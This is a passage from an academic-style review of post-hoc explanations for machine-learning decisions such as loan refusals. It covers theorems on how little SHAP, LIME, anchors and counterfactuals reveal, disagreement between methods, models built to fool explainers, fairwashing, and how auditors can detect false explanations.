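$$\tilde{g}(z) = g(z) + \frac{1}{k}\,\sin\!\bigl(k\,\langle \nabla f(x) - \nabla g(x),\, z - x\rangle\bigr)\,\varphi(z)$$

The function $\varphi$ equals 1 at the applicant and 0 outside the small ball. The ripple is never higher than $1/k$, but at the applicant it changes the gradient from that of $g$ to that of $f$. With a large enough $k$ and a suitable $\varphi$, the patched model stays within the limit on steepness.

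The argument for SHAP on trees is similar. Marginal SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such case. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each sampled case in a tiny box, assign any output to that box, and adjust the output elsewhere to restore the average.

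Collecting more explanations doesn't help against models this flexible. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, because the patches around different applicants can be small enough not to touch. A consumer group that gathered gradients for a thousand refused applicants still couldn't rule out any list of decisions for a new sample.

Anchors that overlap are an exception, as the loan model shows. Suppose one applicant learns that the lender refuses 75% of people with high debt. Another learns that it refuses 50% of people with high debt who live in P, and that half of all people with high debt live there. Together they can infer that the lender refuses everyone with high debt who lives outside P, a rule without exceptions that neither explanation contained.

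### Knowledge that makes an explanation informative

The ripple works because the gradient can change abruptly. If the recipient knows a limit $\beta$ on how fast it changes, the gradient at one point restricts the model's behaviour nearby. For a change of $t$ in a single feature,

$$f(x+t) \;\ge\; f(x) + f'(x)\,t - \frac{\beta}{2}\,t^2$$

Suppose another lender approves applicants who score 0.5 or more. An applicant scores 0.45, and at their current income the score rises at a rate of 0.02 per extra £1,000. The lender guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.001 for each £1,000 of income. If the applicant earned £3,000 more and nothing else changed, their score would be at least 0.45 + 0.06 − 0.0045 = 0.5055, enough for approval. Without the guarantee, the applicant could not conclude anything about their score at a higher income, even one only £1 higher.

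A guarantee of this kind needs to hold only near the input being explained. A lender could report the gradient and a radius within which the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate. Günther and colleagues prove that this is informative even if the model can behave erratically outside that radius.

Counterfactuals are more informative when the model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the rate at which its score can change is limited. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the counterfactual case clears the threshold by a margin $m$, then every case within a distance of $m/L$ gets the same decision. The lender also has to report the counterfactual case's score, because the decision alone doesn't reveal the margin.

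Two kinds of explanation can guarantee something about a model's decisions without any limit on the model. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 guarantees the same decision for every case it covers, except for a set of cases that a random applicant has zero probability of belonging to. A counterfactual that is truly the nearest one guarantees that every case closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. In practice, a lender usually can't guarantee that its software has found the nearest counterfactual, and Ribeiro and colleagues require anchors to have a precision of only 0.95.

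### Inferring what a change would do

Informativeness covers anything a recipient could learn. A refused applicant usually has a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) studies whether people can answer such questions from feature attributions alone.

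The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

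Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether the model rises or falls as the feature increases. The test has a sensitivity (how often it detects a rise when there is one) and a specificity (how often it correctly reports that there is none). Bilodeau and colleagues measure both on the least favourable models in the class. If that class is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, then for every possible way of reading the attribution,

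$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

These attribution methods are no better than a coin toss for inferring how the model behaves near the applicant, because the attributions also depend on how it behaves far away. Changing the model only far from the applicant can produce any attribution while leaving its behavior nearby the same.

A feature can have a negative attribution even when increasing it slightly would raise the model's output. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $x$ is the only feature. The applicant is at $x = 1$, and the comparison group has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 3/4. A complete method must attribute to the feature the whole difference between the applicant's output and the group's average output, which is $(a - 1) - \tfrac{3}{4}a = \tfrac{a}{4} - 1$. The slope at the applicant is $2a - 1$. With $a = 2$, the attribution is −1/2 and the slope is +3. If $a$ is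 drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two signs disagree about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with comparison groups like this one, the rate stays above a quarter when a higher power replaces the square.

They also tested ordinary neural networks, in case training on real data produces better-behaved models than the theorem allows for. On each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which way to move a feature to raise the output and at identifying features that hardly affect it. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of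 the five tabular datasets, but no method did so on the three image datasets.

The SHAP values in these results may be correct, but they measure something other than the effect of a 10% rise in income. A more direct way to learn that effect is to change the income and run the model again. For a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A lender can complete these runs overnight, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter can't run the model.

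### Tests on models with known workings

The theorems concern what people can infer from a correct explanation. Whether LIME or SHAP describes a given model correctly must be tested by experiment, which is hard because nobody can say what the right explanation of an opaque model is. Researchers often rely on indirect measures. One is to remove the features with the largest attributions and see how far the output drops. Another is to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, but Sarpong and Commey point out that complete methods pass this check automatically. The refused applicant's SHAP values pass it for both the original loan model and the twin.

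A better test uses models whose workings the researchers know. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) built models as sums of separate effects, so that they could compare each effect's true contribution with the one given by the explanation. They measured error by the angle between the two lists of contributions, on a scale where 0 means the same direction, 1 unrelated, and 2 opposite. The table gives the average errors on two datasets, one of home-equity credit applications released by FICO and the other of defendants scored by COMPAS.

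| Data | Type of model | Error of LIME | Error of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |

On the first credit model, LIME's explanations were on average almost unrelated to the true contributions, while SHAP's were nearly perfect. The comparison favours SHAP, because the model's output is a sum and SHAP recovers exactly the true contributions to it. LIME estimates how the output changes near the case, so Carmichael and Scheirer had to convert its coefficients into contributions before comparing the two methods.

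SHAP's success here is compatible with the negative theorems, because an explanation can be completely faithful in one case and still give no grounds for predicting another. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, the SHAP value for an income of £30,000 is exactly that income's contribution to the score minus the average contribution of income. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative for such sums when each function may be a tree of any depth. The applicant learns what £30,000 contributes but can conclude nothing about £31,000.

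SHAP did worse when features interacted, as debt and postcode do in the loan model. Carmichael and Scheirer also tested the methods on 2,000 artificial formulas they generated. SHAP had the lowest errors overall, but every method's errors grew as the formulas included more features and interactions. The methods sometimes produced no explanation at all. SHAP produced one for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%, mostly the simpler ones. Carmichael and Scheirer reached a similar conclusion in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), where every method they tested eventually misattributed importance, especially when features interacted.

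Testing explanations on artificial data doesn't guarantee that the right answer is known, because a model may predict well using different relationships from those the researchers built into the data. An explanation that correctly reported those relationships would then seem wrong. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as salary affecting the prediction differently for older and younger customers, or one feature cancelling another. Their tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods, an error that users would have been unlikely to notice from the explanations alone.

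Explanations of ordinary trained models are partly faithful. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness as a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. For models of Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For models of wine quality, which use 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. A user who trusted either method's ranking of the wine features would often be wrong.

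### How far the theorems reach

The negative theorems are about certainty, and a recipient may be satisfied with less. Suppose a lender truthfully reports an anchor for a refusal with a precision of 95%. A random applicant covered by the rule then has a 95% chance of being refused, which is useful to know. Günther and colleagues still class this anchor as uninformative, because a tree of unlimited depth could put any finite sample of applicants into the remaining 5%. They leave it to future research to study recipients who dismiss models as very improbable instead of impossible.

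In such a version, much would depend on which models training tends to produce. Learning algorithms don't normally add a tiny fluctuation around one applicant. If most trained credit models vary smoothly, a gradient is decent evidence about nearby cases, even though it doesn't rule out any behaviour there. The faithfulness scores for house prices are consistent with this, but the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues show that it doesn't hold for SHAP on questions about small changes, with networks trained in the usual way. An applicant can't tell from the explanation whether it is good evidence about cases near theirs.

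The positive theorems are also weaker than they may sound. A lender's decision tree always has finite depth, so an explanation of it is informative once the recipient knows a limit on that depth. But a tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 end points, each with its own output. In the proof for counterfactuals, the explanation uses one of these end points and leaves the rest unrestricted. The explanation counts as informative, but it restricts the model far too little to help anyone decide whether to reapply.

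The framework covers tabular data, such as credit files, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to later work. For tabular data, the results hold even when a cooperative lender computes every value exactly. Presenting an explanation more clearly can't add information it doesn't contain.

What the recipient already knows about the model matters more than any of these limits. A lender's own developers know what type of model they trained, how deep its trees are and how smooth its scores are, so SHAP values can tell them a good deal. An applicant who receives the same values usually knows none of this. The assumption that almost any model is possible, which may look extreme in a theorem, therefore describes fairly well the position of someone who has only a refusal and an explanation. The lender could narrow the possibilities by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity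 or by choosing a simple model.

### Approximations that people can check

In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that scientists can learn from post-hoc explanations as they do from simplified models, provided they state where the explanation departs from the truth and test what it suggests. Oh calls the first condition "bounded factivity". The second is part of "mediated understanding", in which knowledge comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation, expertise in the field and new evidence.

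Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues (2024). They trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from stained tissue sections and used attributions to see which structures mattered. The best model relied more on nerve tissue and other hormone-producing cells than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually focus on. The attributions also highlighted fat cells. The team then directly measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

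This is a good reason to think that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. Even a badly unfaithful attribution could have led the team to measure that distance, and the measurement would have been just as sound. Oh's argument also draws on Bilodeau and colleagues, whose results support using methods designed for a specific question over general-purpose ones like SHAP.

But this defence depends on being able to check the explanation, and Oh limits it to scientific work with models that researchers can access, expressly setting aside proprietary systems. The diabetes team wanted to learn about diabetes and could measure the tissue regardless of what the model had done, whereas the refused applicant wants to learn about the model itself, which only the lender can run.

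## Why explanations of the same decision disagree

The lender can run the model for the refused applicant and compute several explanations. Each is correct by its own method's standards, but they don't all rank the same feature first.

| What the lender computes | Result |
|---|---|
| LIME, counting only the four closest cases | Steady income 0, low debt 1, postcode P 1 |
| LIME, counting all eight cases equally | Steady income 3/4, low debt 1/4, postcode P 1/4 |
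| SHAP, compared with all applicants | Steady income +5/24, high debt −7/24, outside P −7/24 |
| Anchor with a precision of at least 0.7 | "High debt" or, equally good, "outside P" |
| Nearest counterfactual | "With low debt" or, equally near, "with an address in P" |

The second row comes from widening LIME's neighbourhood until distance no longer matters. Each coefficient is then the approval rate with the feature minus the approval rate without it, which is 3/4 − 0 for a steady income and 1/2 − 1/4 for both low debt and an address in P. Steady income, which had the smallest coefficient, now has the largest.

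Both calculations are correct. The narrow version describes people who differ from this applicant in one feature, and the wide version describes the whole pool. The wide version fits this applicant badly, because with its constant term of −1/4 it gives a score of 1/2, while the model gives 0. That is a reason to prefer a narrower neighbourhood, but LIME's definition doesn't specify the width.

The two counterfactuals matter most to someone who wants to contest the refusal. A lender that shows only "with low debt, you would have got the loan" is telling the truth but hiding the postcode's role, and the applicant can't know that a second, equally short counterfactual exists.

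### Different methods

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference case to compare with, which path to follow from that reference, which altered cases count as near, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. Methods that differ in these choices measure different things, so Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which one is correct usually ill-posed. The disagreement can disappear when the choices match. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a variant of LIME give the same explanation on average if both use the same random noise.

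Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the raw numbers, which they didn't think were comparable. They worried when methods gave different top features, ordered them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

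Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on models trained with COMPAS and German Credit data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for more than one defendant. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features instead of seven. Random sampling can't be the main cause of the disagreement, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much and, for COMPAS, calculated the Shapley values exactly.

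They also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar, though fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage.

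Counterfactual methods also disagree. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, applied ten algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank account field, another changed only the amount of other investments, a third changed all 14 features, and a fourth found no counterfactual. By switching algorithms, a lender could have included any feature it wanted in the explanation.

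### Different runs of one method

Exact SHAP values are easy to compute for three features. With 20 features, the formula uses 524,288 subsets for each feature, so general-purpose software usually estimates the values from a random sample. In the loan example, the exact SHAP values for high debt and the address outside P are equal. If the software drew two of the six feature orders at random, allowing repeats, it would rank one of these features above the other in five runs out of six, and which one ranked higher would be random.

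Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same effect in trained credit models. They kept the model and the applicant fixed and reran SHAP five times, each time drawing a new comparison group of 100 people. The model confidently refused one applicant in the German Credit data. In one run, the top three features for that applicant were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

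That applicant was probably unusual. With the same type of neural network on German Credit, the leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The attribution values changed little in either case, but features with nearly equal values easily swap ranks. Summarising the comparison group by a few typical cases made the runs much more consistent. But it also changed the comparison, and the top three features often differed from those SHAP gave using the full training data.

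*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) compares LIME, SHAP and DiCE by running each 50 times per case, on 50 cases from each of four datasets. DiCE is a counterfactual method that can also score features. The study measured how far down the ranking the order of features stayed reliable. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, SHAP's order stayed reliable further down than LIME's in every case on two datasets, and usually at least as far on the other two. DiCE's results were often close to those of random scores.

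*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports a less worrying result from explaining 120 predictions of a random forest that classifies people by income. LIME's attributions for age, as a share of the total, varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's, but for the typical person both methods kept the same top three features. The comparison group may explain the difference from the credit results. Hwang and colleagues redrew it for each run, while Patel attributes SHAP's variation to the combinations of features that the software samples.

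### Small changes to the input

Suppose a lender's score equals income up to 1 and then stays at 1, as in the earlier gradient example. An applicant with an income of 0.99 scores 0.99, and the gradient is 1. Another with an income of 1.01 scores 1, and the gradient is 0. Their incomes and scores are almost the same, but the first applicant learns that income matters and the second learns that it doesn't.

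Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and found that common methods did badly on this test. According to Galinkin, methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were less consistent than gradient-based ones. Conti and colleagues report a later objection by Agarwal and colleagues that the test assumes the model itself treats similar inputs alike. The income example supports this objection, since both gradients are correct and the model does change at 1. Such instability does not prove that an explanation is faulty, but one applicant's explanation may be useless to another applicant with similar inputs.

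Patel also tested replacing exact ages with the midpoints of three equal bands. The model's predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94%, the predicted class stayed the same, but SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it normally does when the method is rerun. The top three features again stayed the same for the typical person, so someone who reads only that shortlist would notice little. But someone who asks how much age mattered could get a different answer because of a routine decision about data formatting.

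The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores the stability of LIME explanations for four types of tree-based model. On German Credit, the scores ranged from 0.636 for LightGBM to 0.791 for a random forest, whose explanations were also the most stable on the other two datasets.

### The provider's choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that these disagreements make local explanations unsuitable for disputes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

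1. In a dispute, the provider has no incentive to give an explanation that helps the recipient.
2. A complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for its output. There is no mathematically unique way to determine how much each feature contributed.
3. Every explanation method therefore depends on human choices, and different plausible choices lead to different explanations.
4. Tests can exclude methods that ignore the model, but they can't show which of two plausible explanations is more correct.
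5. The provider can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best, and the recipient has no ground for calling that choice wrong.
6. People can use an explanation to contest a decision, seek recourse or build justified trust only if it is correct. In a dispute, they can't count on that.

The third premise has the most evidence. Bordt and colleagues compared attribution methods and also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, using one common type of model.

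The second premise is easier to dispute. Many precise questions about a model have one right answer. Low debt alone would have reversed this refusal, whatever anyone prefers, and high debt has only one correct SHAP value for a given version and comparison group. The model doesn't determine which question the lender ought to answer, but the applicant's purpose often does. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about the debt, while one contesting the decision needs to know about the postcode. So the claim that nothing favours one explanation over another is too strong. The conclusion about disputes still holds, because the lender picks the question and has a reason to avoid the one about the postcode.

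Bordt and colleagues limit their claim to such disputes. In debugging or scientific research, having many explanations to choose from can help. They also accept that good defaults exist in some cases, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood.

### Limiting that choice

If the problem is that the lender chooses the method, a regulator could specify it before anyone sees the results. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend standard, reproducible procedures of this kind, partly because outsiders can rarely detect cherry-picking from the explanations. They define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first under the criterion in force.

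One of their examples shows why a lender has to commit to a criterion for choosing counterfactuals before it explains a decision. The model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved her with two changes, if she were a man earning €28,000, or with three, if she were a year older and had a permanent job and an income of €26,000. Two standard criteria for choosing between these counterfactuals are the fewest changes and the shortest distance on rescaled features. A lender that had committed to the fewest changes would have to give the first counterfactual, which reveals that gender matters. If the lender could choose the criterion afterwards, it could use distance instead and give the second, which is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044) and doesn't mention gender.

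A rule also has to deal with ties. Low debt and an address in P tie under "fewest changes", so the regulator would need to add a tie-break or require both. Sarpong and Commey propose a milder measure, a ten-item checklist on which researchers disclose their assumptions. This would let an expert reproduce an attribution, but it leaves the choice with the provider. Even a strict rule about explanations leaves the lender free to choose among equally accurate models whose explanations of the same refusal differ.

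Reporting several explanations works well in the loan example. If the lender had to list every change to a single feature that reverses the decision, it would list two, and the applicant would learn about the postcode. With more than 100 counterfactuals, someone has to shorten the list, and a lender could choose five that all concern the applicant's finances. Averaging attributions doesn't solve the problem either. The average of the two LIME results is 3/8, 5/8 and 5/8, which describes neither the applicant's close neighbours nor the whole pool. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines explanations from several models, excludes LIME and SHAP because their average robustness scores fell below 0.50, its threshold for high instability.

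*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. A provider then gains less by switching between methods. But agreement doesn't make the explanations faithful, and the lender would have to accept a different model.

Lenders could also report how uncertain their explanations are. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary, but a single run over 9,000 applicants took them about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, present a method that needs fewer model runs to produce LIME-style explanations. It selects the altered cases expected to reduce uncertainty most, then reports each attribution with a measure of confidence.

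With such figures, an applicant would know not to rely on a ranking that the next run might reverse. But the figures cover only the variation between runs of the same method with the same settings. The two LIME results for the loan refusal involve no sampling, so rerunning either calculation would always give the same coefficients, and the lender could report both with complete confidence.

A fixed rule about which explanation to give therefore restrains a lender more than error bars do, but somebody has to check that the lender follows it. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a basic check requires an examiner to run the model, and that an examiner who can do this should test the model directly. For the loan model, the examiner would only need to submit the same file with each postcode and compare the decisions.

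## Whether false explanations can be detected

A lender that picks the most convenient of several correct explanations is still telling the truth, but it could also deceive the applicant by building a model that behaves well when someone probes it or by inventing a reason after the decision. An applicant with one refusal letter has little chance of noticing the deception. Applicants who compare the decisions they received have a better chance, and an auditor who can run the model has the best chance.

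### Models that behave differently when probed

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered files, many of which could not belong to a real person. For example, if the software changes the monthly income but not the annual income, the two no longer agree. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier can often tell such files from real ones, and that a dishonest provider could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real files but follows a harmless rule on artificial ones. LIME and SHAP would then mostly report the harmless rule.

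The test used models that based their decisions on race or gender alone. The table shows how often the attack removed that feature from first place in the explanation.

| Data | Feature the model used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | gender | 91% | 85% |

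In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it. A made-up feature unrelated to race received 0.42 instead.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The models built to fool LIME still made the intended discriminatory decision in every real case, but those built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases because they sometimes misclassified real files as artificial. Models built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, so a provider that doesn't know which method an auditor will use has a harder task.

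In these experiments, LIME and SHAP summarised how the model treated the altered files, which had little to do with how it treated people. Nobody falsified a calculation, so running the methods again would give the same innocent-looking result. Slack and colleagues built the discriminatory models themselves, so their results don't measure how often companies build such models, but they show that an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence when the provider has a motive to hide something.

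The attack wouldn't work on the small loan model, where every altered file is one that a real applicant might send.

### Defences against disguised models

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (*SHLIME*, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. As a defence, they multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined score kept exposing the bias until the provider's detector of artificial files was fairly accurate (an F1 score of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect), and then became gradually less effective. But they tested it only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attack designed for the combination.

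Other defences make the altered files more realistic, so that the model can't distinguish them from real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a variant of SHAP that compares the applicant with similar people and a variant of LIME that obeys constraints on which files are possible. Both weaken the attack, but an expert has to write the constraints by hand. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also covers methods that generate realistic data for the explainer. Realism can make explanations misleading, as when the conditional version of SHAP attributed influence to a postcode that the model ignored.

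In Carmichael and Scheirer's defence, the auditor collects the model's decisions on real cases, then checks whether its decision on each artificial file agrees with those on the most similar real cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is treating artificial files differently. On real-world datasets, this method detected the disguised models and revealed the features that the disguise concealed. The auditor does not need access to the model's internals, but must be able to submit files and see the decisions.

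Detecting one known attack is much easier than certifying that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Fair reasoning depends on what would happen if someone's race or gender were different, and observed cases can't establish that without assumptions about causes. Submitting two files that differ only in race would show whether the model uses that field, but not whether it uses another field, such as a postcode, as a proxy for race.

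### A fair-looking stand-in

A provider can also keep its model unchanged and present a different model as the explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Goethals and colleagues also apply the word to a bank that gives a harmless counterfactual instead of a revealing one.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested a more blatant version. The provider trains a short list of if-then rules to imitate the real model's decisions while treating groups more equally than the model does, then shows people the rules.

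In the loan example, the lender could claim that it approves everyone with a steady income and low debt, and nobody else. This false rule gives the same decision as the real model for seven of the eight combinations. The real model approves half the applicants in P and a quarter of those outside it, whereas the false rule would approve a quarter of each group. Only applicants with a steady income, high debt and an address in P could contradict the false rule, because the real model approves them and the false rule would reject them. They have no reason to ask for an explanation, since they got their loans.

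In one of the two situations Aïvodji and colleagues considered, a group of people sues and the provider has to give all of them the same explanation. They judged each explanation, which was a rule list, by how often it agreed with the real model and by how much its rate of favourable predictions differed between two groups.

| Model | Gap under the real model | Gap under the rule list | Agreement with the real model |
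|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (women and men) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (Black and white defendants) | 17 points | 8 points | 74.8% |

Some people could detect these stand-ins by applying the rules to their own file. About a quarter of the people in the reoffending data would get a different result from the one they received, as would about one in eleven in the income data. If they compared results, the provider would have many mismatches to explain.

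In the other situation, the provider answers each complaint separately and can prepare a new rule list for each person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the income model. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women with similar files, so none of the women could have found anything wrong with her own explanation.

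A larger group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that a stand-in model built for one group can also justify later decisions about other people. It concludes that detection will be difficult in practice.

### What one customer can detect

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that nobody can tell from a single explanation whether a provider is hiding the real reason for its decision. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives some other reason. The provider makes its decision using every feature, then finds a rule that gives the same decision for this customer using only features it is willing to mention. The customer can check that the explanation describes their own file and fits the decision,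 but a false explanation passes both checks.

There is always a rule that gives the same decision without using the feature to be hidden. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a steady income and high debt, and wants to hide its use of the postcode. There are 16 possible rules that use only income and debt, and 8 of them refuse this applicant. The share is always half, because every rule that refuses a particular person has an opposite that accepts them.

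### What two customers can detect

If a lender tells a refused applicant that it refuses everyone with high debt, one approved customer with high debt proves the statement false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two customers an incoherent pair if they match on every feature the lender admits to using but get different decisions. Such a pair proves that the model uses something else.

In the loan example, the refused applicant forms an incoherent pair with anyone who has a steady income, high debt and an address in P, which describes one applicant in eight. Two applicants chosen at random form an incoherent pair only one time in 32, so most people who compared their explanations would find no incoherence. If incomes and debts were recorded as amounts, hardly any two files would match exactly.

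The comparison also depends on what the lender's explanation commits it to. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that an explanation works like a rule, so that everyone the stated reason applies to gets the same decision. "High debt was the main factor" isn't a rule of this kind, so an approved customer with high debt doesn't contradict it. A lender is therefore less likely to be caught if it gives a vague reason instead of a precise one.

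To find out how rare incoherent pairs are in more realistic data, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit. They treated 4 of its 24 features as ones a lender would want to hide (employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner). They then gave each of 50 applicants the hidden features of the other 49 in turn. Changing all four features altered the decision in 4.25% of cases, while changing only sex and personal status altered it in 0.27%.

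"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" estimates that finding a contradiction with 99% confidence would take 160 pairs of applications if all four features vary and 2,555 if only sex and personal status does. These estimates look too high, because the rates the paper reports imply roughly 106 and 1,700 pairs. Its figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. One applicant couldn't test that many pairs, but an organisation could by sending out testers, as anti-discrimination groups already do with real bouncers. The provider can make this harder by limiting how many applications it accepts from one source. If it can recognise invented profiles, it could also treat testers differently from real customers.

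Finding no incoherent pair doesn't clear the provider, since a pair not yet checked might be incoherent. Stronger discrimination generally produces more incoherent pairs, so the test is most likely to catch the providers that discriminate most.

### Auditing many explanations at once

An auditor could look for false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that many applicants received, instead of waiting for two applicants whose cases match. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases this would take. The paper's auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but can't choose the applicants or run the model on anyone else.

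They describe a local explanation for an applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who satisfies the if-then rule, and $g_x$ gives them all the same decision. For LIME or a gradient, the region is the neighbourhood where the weighted sum is supposed to match $f$. SHAP doesn't fit this description because its values don't come with a region.

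The auditor tests how often the explanation is wrong about people in its own region, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the local loss:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr)$$

The auditor picks a tolerance $\gamma$, such as 5%, and estimates the share of applicants whose explanation has a loss of at least $\gamma$.

Suppose the lender explains refusals with the anchor "high debt" and claims that it holds for at least 95% of the people it covers. In a sample of 100 applicants, about 50 have high debt, and 12 or 13 of them have a loan, so the auditor would see at once that the claim is false.

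This was easy because the anchor covers half of all applicants. Let $\lambda$ be the share of applicants in the smallest region that any of the explanations covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With far fewer cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds, apart from logarithmic factors, with a sample of about

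$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the relative error allowed in the tolerance, and $\epsilon_2$ is the error allowed in the estimated share. The procedure splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations given to the other half.

Checking a few cases from each of many regions does not, in general, give a good estimate of how accurate the explanations are overall. The proof constructs models for which a handful of cases from a region gives no information about whether that region's explanation is accurate.

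### Why more features make auditing harder

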